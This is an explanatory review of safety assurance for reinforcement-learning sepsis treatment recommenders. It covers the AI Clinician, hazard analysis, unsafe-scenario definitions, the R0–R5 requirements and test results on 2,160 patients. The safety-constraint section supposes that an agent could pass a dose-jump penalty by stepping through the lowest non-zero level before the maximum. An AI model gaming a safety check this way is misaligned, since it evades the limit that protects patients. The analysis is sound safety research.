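# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning treatment recommenders: hazards, unsafe scenarios and safety constraints

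## Learned treatment recommenders and safety cases: the background

A treatment recommender is software that proposes a treatment or dose for an individual patient, which a clinician can accept or reject. Developers can write its rules by hand from clinical guidelines or derive them from past patients' records by reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose the sequence of actions that brings the largest total reward. A recommender built with RL may propose doses that few clinicians would have given. Software must depart from current practice to improve on it, but these departures are also why the developers should give hospitals and regulators an argument that the system is safe.

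The most complete published attempts at such an argument concern sepsis treatment, particularly the AI Clinician. This system from Imperial College London suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline on managing sepsis, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs lose their supply of blood and oxygen. Clinicians respond with fluid, usually a salt solution, to refill the circulation, and add vasopressors in more severe cases. Once fluid alone no longer maintains blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in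 *Artificial intelligence in health care*, report a hospital mortality of over 40% for these patients. Clinicians usually adjust vasopressor doses according to mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, measured in mm Hg.

Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but too much of either treatment is also harmful. Excess fluid builds up in the body, including the lungs. Too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to increase the risk of bleeding and stroke, as Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in their safety study of the AI Clinician, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

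Guidelines still leave clinicians much of the choice. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours (2.4 litres for someone weighing 80 kg), based on low-certainty evidence. They also suggest vasopressors if blood pressure stays low after the initial fluid, based on very low-certainty evidence. The initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg has moderate support, though the suggested range for patients aged 65 or older is 60 to 65 mm Hg. If the circulation is still failing after the first 30 mL/kg, clinicians may continue with a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy, depending on the patient and the hospital.

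Large trials have not settled whether early treatment should favour fluid or vasopressors. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 adults with septic shock, at 51 sites in three countries, to either early vasopressors with restricted fluid or more fluid with later vasopressors. Over the first 24 hours, the early-vasopressor group received a median of 1.1 litres less fluid and started vasopressors about an hour sooner. By day 90, the median patient in each group had spent 76 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid in the lungs was the only complication that clearly differed (5.0% with more fluid, 0.6% with less). An earlier trial, *Early restrictive or liberal fluid management for sepsis* (2023), found no significant difference in mortality by day 90.

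Equal averages have two possible explanations. The balance of fluid and vasopressor may matter little within the range that the trials covered, or some patients may do better with more fluid and others worse, so that the gains and losses cancel. A personalised recommender has much more to offer if patients do differ in this way, and developers have generally assumed that they do. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), an early application of RL to sepsis, starts from the premise that individuals respond very differently to the same intervention.

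### How the AI Clinician works

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built the system from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of records from one Boston hospital. For each patient, they divided up to 72 hours of data from around the onset of sepsis into four-hour steps. RL also needs states, actions, a reward and a policy.

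A state is the agent's description of the patient at one step. The researchers started from 48 variables, including age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment already given. A clustering algorithm sorted all recorded steps into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state. The model does not distinguish between patients in the same group. Two further states, death and discharge, end the sequence.

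An action is a pair of doses, one for each treatment, for the next four hours. The researchers defined five levels for each treatment: no dose, and the four quartiles of the doses clinicians had given. Combining the levels of the two treatments gives 25 possible actions.

| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
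| 2 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 3 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 4 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 5 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

The software converts each dose level back into a number by taking the median recorded dose within it. The levels are broad, and the top fluid level has no upper limit, so 600 mL counts as the same action as the 2,400 mL that the guideline suggests for an 80 kg patient at the start of treatment.

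The agent tries to collect a reward that comes only at the end of the sequence. The reward is plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and minus 100 if the patient had died. The researchers deliberately chose this over a reward for good blood pressure. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argue that treatments which improve short-term measurements such as blood pressure or urine output can still worsen long-term survival. The argument is clinically persuasive, but the choice has a safety drawback because the reward does not penalize an untreated drop in blood pressure in itself. The agent can learn to avoid such a drop only to the extent that the Boston records connect it with later deaths.

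A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The clinicians' policy is the pattern of decisions that doctors and nurses took in the recorded data, and RL searches for a policy that would earn more. To compare actions it uses the Q-value, the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \;\middle|\; s, a, \pi \,\right]$$

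Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. The AI Clinician uses γ = 0.99, so a survival reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 90 points instead of 100. Without the discount, a Q-value translates directly into a risk of death. If an action leads to survival in 80% of cases and death in 20%, its Q-value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

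To find the best policy, the researchers counted how often each action in each state had led to each possible next state, and converted the counts into probabilities. The policy iteration algorithm then started from a random policy, computed the Q-values, switched each state to its highest-valued action, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing. This produced a table with one recommended action for each of the 750 states. The recommendation depends only on the current state, not on how the patient reached it. This is offline RL, in which the agent learns only from recorded decisions, without experimenting on patients.

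When clinicians rarely gave a particular dose, the data contain little evidence about it, and a few patients who happened to survive could make it look excellent. The researchers therefore discarded transitions that appeared fewer than five times in the data, which limited the agent to choices that clinicians had made with some regularity. This is a modest standard, however. According to the 2019 reply, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, so in the other 237 states no more than 5% had.

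On average, the finished policy gives less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Its developers, Komorowski and colleagues, estimated from past records that it would also save more lives. But they call it "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and describe the four-hour step as a coarse compromise between the available data and the need to follow sudden changes.

### Why a dose has no answer key

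Many AI systems are already approved for clinical use, but according to the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* project page, they mainly reproduce predictive tasks that people usually perform, such as classifying skin lesions. Testing such a classifier is laborious but conceptually simple. The developers collect images, obtain a reference diagnosis for each (from a biopsy, say) and count the classifier's errors. Reference diagnoses can be wrong too, but the correct diagnosis does not depend on what anyone decided to do about the lesion.

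A dose recommendation has no such fact recorded beside it. Each patient received one course of treatment and had one outcome, so the record doesn't show what would have happened on another dose. The clinician's dose cannot serve as the correct answer, because the system is meant to improve on it. The guideline cannot serve either, because much of it rests on low-certainty evidence and it leaves the amounts open at exactly the points where clinicians disagree. Survival is a poor marker for a single decision, because patients can survive a bad dose or die after a good one, and many other decisions come between the dose and day 90.

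The trial by Peake and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge the AI Clinician by outside evidence. Like the AI Clinician, the trial's early-vasopressor strategy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor, but it gave patients no extra days alive and out of hospital. This hardly refutes the system, because the trial applied one strategy to a whole group in the first 24 hours after emergency arrival, whereas the AI Clinician varies its doses from patient to patient and was trained on people in intensive care. But the result does undermine the argument that favouring vasopressors is an improvement in itself.

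Clinicians who disagree about the best dose may still agree that certain doses are bad. Festor and colleagues base their safety work on this, writing that sepsis has no gold standard of resuscitation but that some decisions are "obviously" dangerous. Developers can therefore test a recommender against a list of dangerous decisions without knowing the best one. However, a recommender that avoids every decision on the list may still give mediocre or harmful treatment in ways that nobody thought to include.

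### From a hazard to a limit on recommendations

Safety engineers take several steps to turn a clinical concern into a constraint that software can satisfy, and they have a term for the result of each step.

A hazard is a situation in care that could harm a patient if nobody controls it. For example, a patient with sepsis may have low blood pressure and get no treatment for it. If this continues, the organs fail and the patient may die. An intensive-care doctor would recognise the situation on sight, but searching a database for it requires first defining how low the pressure must be and how little treatment counts as none.

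An unsafe scenario defines a hazard numerically, as a combination of patient state and treatment that can be measured in the data. Festor and colleagues defined four such scenarios. One represents untreated low blood pressure as a mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg in a patient who receives no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour.

A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must not do, to control the hazard. In this example, the system must not recommend withholding both treatments from a patient whose pressure is that low. A safety constraint is a limit on the agent's recommendations meant to satisfy the requirement. The developers might remove the prohibited dose pairs from the available actions whenever MAP is below 55. Festor and colleagues instead deducted points for such decisions during training so that the agent would learn to avoid them.

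A recommender can satisfy its constraint in every case and still leave part of the hazard uncontrolled, because a numerical rule may not match the hazard exactly. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and theirs is 10 mmHg below the guideline's usual target. An untreated 40-year-old with a MAP of 58 is below that target and possibly in danger, but the rule does not cover them. The rule also covers dying patients whose doctors have decided, for good reasons, to stop active treatment. The researchers tried to exclude these patients but acknowledge that some will have remained in the data.

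A safety case gathers all this into one structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Habli and colleagues think much of its value comes from the process of writing it, because developers have to state assumptions that would otherwise stay implicit, and others can then dispute them. Festor and colleagues organised their study around AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a staged method for building the machine-learning part of such a case.

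Habli and colleagues doubt that a recommender needs less safety assurance than an automatic pump just because a clinician makes the final decision. A clinician who accepts the software's advice without working out their own answer is no safeguard, but one who works it out every time gains little from the software. The safety case therefore has to cover the clinician and the software together, and in a busy unit the two may behave in ways no one expected at the design stage. Habli and colleagues conclude that developers cannot fully resolve safety questions before deployment and should keep revising the case as experience accumulates.

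Even so, a hospital has to decide whether to start using the system's advice in patient care. At that point, its only evidence comes from experts, old records, retrained models, simulations and tests in which no patient's treatment depends on the output. The question is which safety claims this evidence can support.

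## Hazard analysis by experts: the sudden change of vasopressor dose

Experts can begin work on a recommender's safety before it is trained, provided they have a description of how staff will use it and a systematic way of asking what could go wrong at each step. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) drew up a clinical workflow for a sepsis recommender, listed the hazards of giving vasopressors within that workflow, and chose one, a sudden change of dose, for closer study. They found that an existing RL agent was prone to such changes, so they retrained it and set out the result as a safety argument.

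They started from an agent that Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues published in 2017. It uses the same database, 25 possible actions and four-hour steps as the AI Clinician, but estimates the Q-values with a neural network.

### The workflow

The workflow begins with screening for sepsis, which staff suspect when a patient has an early warning score (the sum of points for abnormal vital signs) above 3 and at least one red flag, such as a newly altered mental state. A doctor first proposes doses of fluids and vasopressors according to current practice, then sees the doses the agent recommends and makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs and usually adjusts the amounts at the bedside within the doctor's general instructions.

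Most advisory systems show their recommendation before the doctor chooses a dose. Jia and colleagues had the doctor choose first, so that a later trial could measure how much the advice changes doctors' decisions, including through automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for further information. One such measure, described in the doctoral thesis that contains the study, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021), is the number of times a doctor's first dose was correct but the final dose, after the advice, was not.

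The researchers would allow hospitals to drop the doctor's initial proposal once staff had come to trust the agent. That proposal is the only step where someone works out a dose without having seen the agent's, so a hazard analysis of the workflow with this step doesn't apply to the workflow without it.

### Six hazards from five guidewords

The team used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which is based on the Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP) that chemical engineers developed. In a HAZOP, engineers follow each flow of material through a plant and use a fixed list of guidewords to ask how it could depart from what the designers intended. SHARD does the same for flows of information. Its guidewords are omission (something intended does not happen), commission (something unintended happens), early, late and incorrect.

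The team consisted of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive-care consultant. They applied the guidewords to the last step of the workflow, giving the vasopressor, and identified six hazards. The harms in the table come from the full analysis in Jia's thesis.

| Guideword | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No vasopressor given | Blood pressure stays low |
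| Commission | Unnecessary vasopressor given | Irregular heartbeat, for example |
| Incorrect | Wrong vasopressor given | Adverse drug reaction |
| Incorrect | Wrong single dose given | Unspecified danger to the patient |
| Incorrect | Sudden change between two consecutive doses | After a sharp drop: very low blood pressure, stroke, kidney failure, heart attack. After a sharp rise: high blood pressure, irregular heartbeat, stroke, raised pressure in the skull, fluid in the lungs |
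| Late | Vasopressor delayed | Blood pressure stays low, higher risk of death |

A sudden change is a separate hazard because a dose that is reasonable in itself can still be dangerous if it differs sharply from the previous one. Clinicians normally change vasopressor doses gradually. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a new infusion rate takes effect almost at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives the longer half-life of fluids, which runs to hours, as its reason for concentrating on vasopressors. It also explains that RL agents are exposed to this hazard because an agent that picks the best action for the current state has nothing built in to keep it near the dose it chose four hours earlier.

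The team left out the hazard of starting vasopressors early because researchers were still debating whether to start them sooner in sepsis. Since nobody had shown that starting early was harmless, the debate was a reason to mark the hazard as uncertain but hardly a reason to drop it. The trial by Peake and colleagues has since provided some reassurance, but its early group started only about an hour sooner, so we can infer little from it about this agent. According to the 2020 paper, clinicians gave vasopressors 15% of the time, and the original agent recommended them 38% of the time.

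"Commission" has a similar gap. For unnecessary vasopressors, the thesis lists a nurse who treats the wrong patient and a doctor who orders the drug after a misunderstanding at handover. It lists no cause in the agent, because the team counted an unnecessary recommendation by the agent as an incorrect dose. This classification matters because the safety test covered only sudden changes, so it did not examine whether the agent recommends vasopressors to patients who need none.

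### Nineteen causes of one hazard

To find causes, the team worked backwards through the workflow, asking at each step what could go wrong within it and what could already be wrong with the information or instructions coming into it. For instance, a patient may get no vasopressor because an overworked nurse forgets it or because the doctor never made a final decision. The type of error can change between steps. If the agent produces no recommendation (an omission), the doctor may decide later than planned (a delay).

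For the sudden change of dose, this produced 19 causes. Sorted by where they arise, they look like this:

| Source | Causes |
|---|---|
| Equipment (3) | Kinked line; failed or badly fitted pump; line disconnected from the patient |
| People (6) | Drug never added to the infusion bag or syringe; nurse prepares the wrong dose; nurse adjusts the dose inappropriately; doctor fails to check the current dose; doctor's own proposal contains a sharp change; doctor accepts a sharp change from the agent |
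| Model (5) | Patient features insufficient; reward too coarse; cost function inappropriate; training settings not optimised; training data inappropriate |
| Data entering the model (5) | Corrupted data; another patient's features; wrong values, for example through a mix-up of units; another patient's test results; incorrect test results |

The categories in the table overlap. A pump can fail by itself or because someone fitted the syringe badly, and a doctor can accept a sharp dose change only if the agent recommends one. Still, most of the causes in the table lie outside the model, and several would exist in a hospital without AI.

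The table does not show the relative importance of these causes. Jia and colleagues define risk in the usual way, as a combination of the severity and likelihood of harm. They graded severity on a scale from an NHS standard for health software, and rated the sudden change "major/considerable", among the highest grades in their analysis. But their hazard tables contain no likelihoods, so a reader cannot tell whether a hospital should worry more about the agent or about kinked lines.

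The five model causes are also much vaguer than the rest. A nurse can look for a kinked line, but "insufficient" features and an "inappropriate" cost function could explain almost any fault in any RL system. In the thesis, the same five appear as causes of a wrong single dose. Jia attributes this to a limit of SHARD. Conventional software has a modest number of blocks with distinct functions, so an analyst can trace an error from one block to the next. In a neural network, every layer connects fully to the next and a single neuron has no recognisable function, so the analyst cannot trace an error inside the network. Experts can work out that the agent might recommend a sharp change and what would follow, but they have to run the agent to learn whether it does.

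### Requirements R0 to R5

The team next looked for the point where an error in the model would reach a person. That point lies between the agent's recommendation and the doctor's final decision, and the error to prevent there is a sharp change in the recommended dose. From this they derived one overall safety requirement, R0: sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Five further requirements support it, one for each model cause:

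- R1: the patient features must be sufficient for the agent to control sudden changes.
- R2: the reward must allow the agent to recognise the desired clinical outcome.
- R3: the cost function, the quantity that training minimises, must penalise hazardous behaviour.
- R4: the developers must optimise the training settings on a separate validation dataset.
- R5: the developers must select patients by recognised criteria for sepsis.

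They left the five data causes to the designers of the user interface.

Jia and colleagues then trained the 2017 agent with small adaptations and matched each feature of the design to a requirement. For R1, the agent received 47 features, including vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment already given. For R2, it earned 15 points if the patient was alive at 90 days and lost 15 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards based on organ failure and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. The original developers had used survival to discharge, but Jia and colleagues preferred 90-day survival because patients who are unlikely to survive sometimes choose to go home. For R3, the cost function already contained one penalty, but it applied to extreme Q-values, not to doses. For R4, the team tuned the settings by hand on the validation data, and for R5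 it used the international Sepsis-3 definition.

The agent now met all five supporting requirements on paper. The researchers note that one could therefore declare R0 satisfied too, but they decided to test R0.

### The test on 2,160 patients

For each of 2,160 patients whose records were kept out of training, the study found the largest change in vasopressor dose between consecutive four-hour steps. It counted changes above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as hazardous. For comparison, clinicians usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 high and rarely go above 1.0.

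| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original agent | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified agent | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The original agent recommended at least one such change for more than a third of the patients. (The 2020 paper gives 57 patients for the clinicians instead of 60, which makes no practical difference.) The agent's result is the study's most useful finding because it concerns the requirements as well as the agent. The design met R1 to R5 but failed R0 by a wide margin, and without the test, a safety case built on R1 to R5 would have looked complete. Meeting the supporting requirements therefore did not guarantee meeting the one they were supposed to support.

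In the 2020 paper, Jia and colleagues also compared the dose each patient received with the dose the agent would have recommended. They found the lowest mortality where the two agreed and took this as a sign that the policy was valid. The modified agent later showed the same pattern, even though one agent had sudden changes in 35% of patients and the other in 8%, so this check is of no use for detecting the hazard.

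### The two modifications

To reduce the sudden changes, the researchers gave the agent one more feature, the change in vasopressor dose relative to the previous dose. (The total of 48 features in their description matches the 2017 model only by coincidence, since they had removed the number of time steps the patient had spent in treatment.) They also added a penalty to the cost function, which became:

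$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_{\text{target}}-Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]+\lambda_1\max\left(|Q(s,a;\theta)|-20,\;0\right)+\lambda_2\max\left(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,\;0\right)$$

Here θ stands for the adjustable weights of the neural network. The squared term is the ordinary training error. It measures how far the network's Q-value for an action lies from a target, which consists of the reward the patient's next step actually brought plus the discounted Q-value of the best action after that:

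$$Q_{\text{target}} = r+\gamma\, Q\left(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\;\theta'\right)$$

The network selects the best next action, and an older copy with weights θ′ estimates that action's value. This arrangement, called a double deep Q-network, keeps the target from shifting with every update. The λ₁ term comes from the 2017 model and penalizes Q-values beyond ±20, since the reward is only +15 for survival and −15 for death.

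The λ₂ term is the safety constraint. V_change is the agent's recommended vasopressor dose minus the dose in the previous step. As long as the difference is at most 0.75, the penalty is zero. The five dose levels have medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so the largest possible jump, from nothing to the top level, incurs

$$\lambda_2\,(0.786-0.75)=0.036\,\lambda_2$$

The worst possible jump adds little to the loss unless λ₂ is large. With λ₂ = 1, it adds as much as a Q-value error of 0.19 points, on a scale where survival and death are 30 points apart. For it to add as much as a one-point error, λ₂ would have to be about 28. Neither paper gives the value of λ₂.

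The threshold also misses some large changes. A jump from the lowest non-zero level to the top one is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, just below the limit, so the agent is not penalised for it and the test does not count it. Jumps to the top from the two levels in between, which amount to 0.651 and 0.516, are also missed. All three exceed 0.5, the point at which clinicians already call the dose itself high. The constraint therefore covers only one of the ten pairs of levels, and an agent that learned to recommend the lowest non-zero dose before going to the maximum would pass the test. There is no sign that this happened on a large scale, as the researchers also plotted every patient's largest change and report that the modified agent's recommendations were much smoother overall. But the 92% of patients outside the hazardous group are only those without a jump between zero and the maximum, and their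 doses did not necessarily change gradually.

It is also unclear how the penalty influenced training. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its weights that lower the loss. V_change depends on the weights only through the choice of the highest-valued action, which a small adjustment usually leaves unchanged. The printed penalty therefore stays constant under almost every small adjustment and doesn't indicate how to change the weights to reduce it. Jia and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on the Q-values themselves, so their software may apply it in a different form from the printed formula. Alternatively, the new feature may have caused most of the reduction in jumps. They made both changes together and report no run with only one of them, so the results don't show which was responsible.

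### How close is close to clinician practice?

The modified agent reduced the number of patients with a hazardous dose change by 77.5%, from 756 to 170. This was still nearly three times the number under the clinicians, and with 2,160 patients the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Jia and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the modified agent met R0.

They could do so because R0 contains no number. If they had set a limit beforehand of twice the clinicians' rate, the agent would have failed. They also justify the conclusion by saying that the agent met R0 through the supporting requirements R1 to R5, which is odd because those requirements had already proved insufficient for the original agent. The agent did improve, but the claim that it improved enough rests on the researchers' own judgement, made after they had seen the result.

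The clinicians' 3% is also an uncertain benchmark. Because the records use four-hour steps, a gradual increase from zero to the maximum dose can look the same as a sudden one. Some of the 60 patients may have had gradual increases, in which case clinicians make fewer sudden changes than the count suggests and R0 should have been stricter. The agent's recommendations could also be less abrupt in practice than they appear, since a nurse might phase in a large change.

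The test also used records of patients treated by clinicians, not by the agent, so each patient's condition at each step reflected the clinicians' doses. If the agent recommended the maximum dose and the patient received nothing, the next recorded state was that of a patient without the drug. In real use, the agent's doses might be steadier or more erratic than in the test. The researchers also retrained the agent in response to the test and then repeated the test on the same 2,160 patients. A new set of patients, ideally from another hospital, would have provided a fairer test.

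The modified agent behaved more safely, but its estimated benefit was smaller. The researchers used past records to estimate the reward each policy would earn. The original agent's advantage over clinicians was 3.74 points and the modified agent's was 0.91, so about three-quarters of the expected benefit disappeared. Jia's thesis presents this as a reasonable exchange of benefit for safety. That may be right if such estimates are reliable, but the drop could also mean that much of the original agent's apparent superiority depended on abrupt treatment that no clinician would want to copy.

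### Bow-tie diagrams

Jia and colleagues used bow-tie diagrams to show what, besides the requirements for the model, could keep a bad recommendation from harming the patient. The event to be avoided is in the middle of the diagram. The threats that could cause it fan out to the left and its consequences to the right. Along each line the analyst places safety barriers, which are groups of controls that make the event less likely or its consequences less serious.

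They drew two linked diagrams. The first centres on the agent's recommendation of a sudden change, and its threats are the five model causes. For example, it shows three controls against an inappropriate cost function, of which two are part of the model's design, including the new penalty, and one is part of its evaluation. The second diagram centres on a sudden change in the drug the patient actually receives. The agent's bad recommendation is one of several threats here, along with the kinked line. The barriers include the alarm on the infusion pump and nurses who check with the doctor when a dose worries them.

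This format lets a consultant, a nurse and a programmer all see where protection is weak. Jia and colleagues add that one can check whether the diagrams cover every threat by comparing them with the table of causes. That comparison would reveal a cause that someone forgot to copy into the diagram, but not one that the team never thought of.

One new barrier, interpretability, was meant to help the doctor make an informed final decision. The researchers trained a simpler model, a random forest, to predict whether the modified agent would recommend any vasopressor. They then scrambled one patient feature at a time to see how much the predictions worsened. An overall organ-failure score mattered most, blood pressure and white-cell count ranked high, and gender hardly mattered. These results make clinical sense, which gives some reassurance that the agent was not relying on irrelevant features.

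However, the analysis does little to guard against sudden dose changes. The random forest predicted only whether the patient should get a vasopressor, and the researchers deliberately left out the size of the dose. The analysis also gives only a general ranking of the features behind the agent's behaviour across all patients, whereas a doctor at the bedside who sees a jump from zero to the maximum dose needs to know the reason for that jump in that patient.

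### The goal structure and its open branches

Jia and colleagues brought all this together in a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which represents an argument as a tree. A goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy describes how the author divides a goal into smaller ones. A solution, drawn as a circle at the end of a branch, refers to the evidence. Context notes record the conditions under which a claim is supposed to hold, and a diamond marks a branch that the author has yet to develop.

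The goal at the top is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is controlled. The researchers chose "controlled" because nobody can eliminate risk in patients this ill. The tree then divides as follows:

- Fluids: undeveloped.
- Vasopressors: the strategy is to argue over each hazard in turn.
  - Sudden change of dose: developed, by way of the barriers.
  - The remaining hazards: undeveloped.

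The researchers claim that the barriers against a sudden dose change are diverse and effective, and they support this claim with six goals. Four goals cover the model's evaluation, design, data preparation and interpretability. The other two cover the clinicians and their training, and the infusion pump. The table of dose changes is the evidence for the evaluation goal, while the design goal is divided into R1 to R4, each with its own evidence. For the clinicians and the pump, the researchers point to existing safeguards but report no evidence of how well these work.

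The argument is developed for only one of the six vasopressor hazards and not at all for fluid treatment. Jia and colleagues say they focused on a single hazard for brevity. Leaving branches open is normal at this stage, and the diamonds in the diagram mark the gaps. But the top goal covers the treatment as a whole, and one finished branch cannot support it. The researchers intend the analysis to reduce risk before a pilot study and a randomised trial, neither of which they ran.

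The tree also shows that safety depends heavily on the doctor. If the agent still recommends a sudden dose change for 8% of patients, the doctor has to catch those recommendations, but no data support the tree's goal about clinicians.

### What would show that a hazard list is complete?

Arguing over each hazard works only if the list contains all the important ones. Guidewords help because the team must ask the same questions at every step, including the tedious ones. But they cover only the steps someone has drawn, and the answers depend on who takes part. Jia calls clinical knowledge essential for judging which causes are credible, and in this study a single consultant supplied it. The team had no nurse, although the researchers emphasise that nurses make the adjustments at the bedside, and three of the 19 causes involve errors in preparing or adjusting the infusion.

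The list omits some possible hazards. Its six hazards concern a single dose or two consecutive ones, so none specifically covers a series of moderate increases that adds up to far too much. The team expected to analyse fluids separately in a similar way, which could miss dangers in the combination, such as a high vasopressor dose for a patient who mainly needs fluid. The guidewords also include no prompt to ask whether the agent is equally safe for different groups of patients. Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022) examined that question for maternity patients in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*. Their team included Lawton and Habli, two members of the earlier research group.

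System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control, might have prompted some of these. Jia and colleagues cite the STPA handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) for their definition of a hazard but did not use the method. An STPA analyst draws the system as a set of loops in which controllers give instructions and receive feedback. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

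Much of this overlaps with SHARD, but the loops draw attention to feedback. In the sepsis workflow, nurses may adjust the vasopressor many times within the agent's four-hour step. An analyst who drew that loop would probably ask what happens when the agent calculates from a dose that the nurse has since changed. The 19 causes include wrong and corrupted data, but not outdated data. SHARD's "late" could have led the team to the same cause, so the example does not prove that STPA is better. In a fair comparison, separate teams would analyse the same workflow with each method and then compare their lists. If each team found several serious hazards that the other had missed, neither list would be close to complete. Jia and colleagues used one team and one method, so their study gives no estimate of what they missed.

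Patient records can partly check the experts' analysis. In another case study in the thesis, Jia used SHARD to predict why patients might miss their beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, after chest surgery, and then looked for the predicted causes in MIMIC-III with a statistical model. Most of them appeared in the data, and low blood pressure reduced a patient's chance of getting the drug by 21%. One did not, and Jia removed it from the analysis. The method is better at confirming or deleting entries than at finding new ones, because it can only examine what the hospital recorded. For example, MIMIC-III has no information about shift patterns or stress on the ward, so it could not be used to check whether a nurse's workload causes missed or late drugs, as the sepsis analysis repeatedly suggests.

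## Unsafe scenarios counted in patient records

Once experts have defined a dangerous decision in numbers, researchers can search a database to count how often clinicians made it and how often a recommender would have made it for the same patients. Festor and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician, then retrained it to avoid the dangerous decisions and counted again.

According to *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Festor and Komorowski, the study began after Jia identified a hazard in the AI Clinician, which had no fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions. The intensive-care doctors on the team then listed such decisions, including only extreme doses. Festor and Komorowski compare the aim to stopping a driverless car from reversing into a wall, which makes the car safer but not safe in every situation.

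### Four scenarios from two treatments

Because a patient can get too much or too little of either treatment, Festor and colleagues defined four scenarios. Each consists of a condition that puts the patient at risk and a decision that counts as unsafe in that condition.

| Scenario | Patient at risk | Unsafe decision | Decision points at risk | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
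| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and cumulative fluid balance above 10 litres | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

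Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, measured in mm Hg. Doctors have long used it as a rough sign of how full the circulation is. The cumulative balance is the fluid that has gone into the patient minus the fluid that has come out.

None of the four scenarios covers underdosing of the vasopressor alone. Scenario A applies only when the patient gets almost nothing of either treatment. For example, a patient with a MAP of 50 who has already had several litres of fluid and still receives 200 mL an hour without a vasopressor falls outside all four scenarios, although the guideline suggests a vasopressor in this situation.

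Scenario A also excludes cases in which the patient received any dose of vasopressor or as little as 21 mL of fluid an hour. By comparison, the smallest dose of resuscitation fluid in the protocol of the trial by Peake and colleagues was 250 mL. Scenario B's definition does not count it as unsafe to give 0.6 µg/kg/min to a patient with a MAP of 100, though clinicians usually consider that a high dose of norepinephrine.

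The data contained 984,269 decision points, each one time step for one patient. Festor and colleagues do not give the step length in the main text of their paper. The 2018 system used four-hour steps, but with 17,083 admissions of at most 72 hours each, these would produce only about 307,000 decision points. Hourly steps would mean an average of 58 points per admission, which fits the 72-hour limit. If the researchers used the same patients, as their description of the data suggests, the steps were probably an hour long. The step length affects the meaning of "untreated", because an hour without treatment is a much weaker sign of neglect than four hours. With hourly steps, a patient would count as untreated at eleven o'clock if a doctor had given a litre of fluid by ten and was waiting until noon to see its effect.

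### Clinicians, the original agent and the retrained agent

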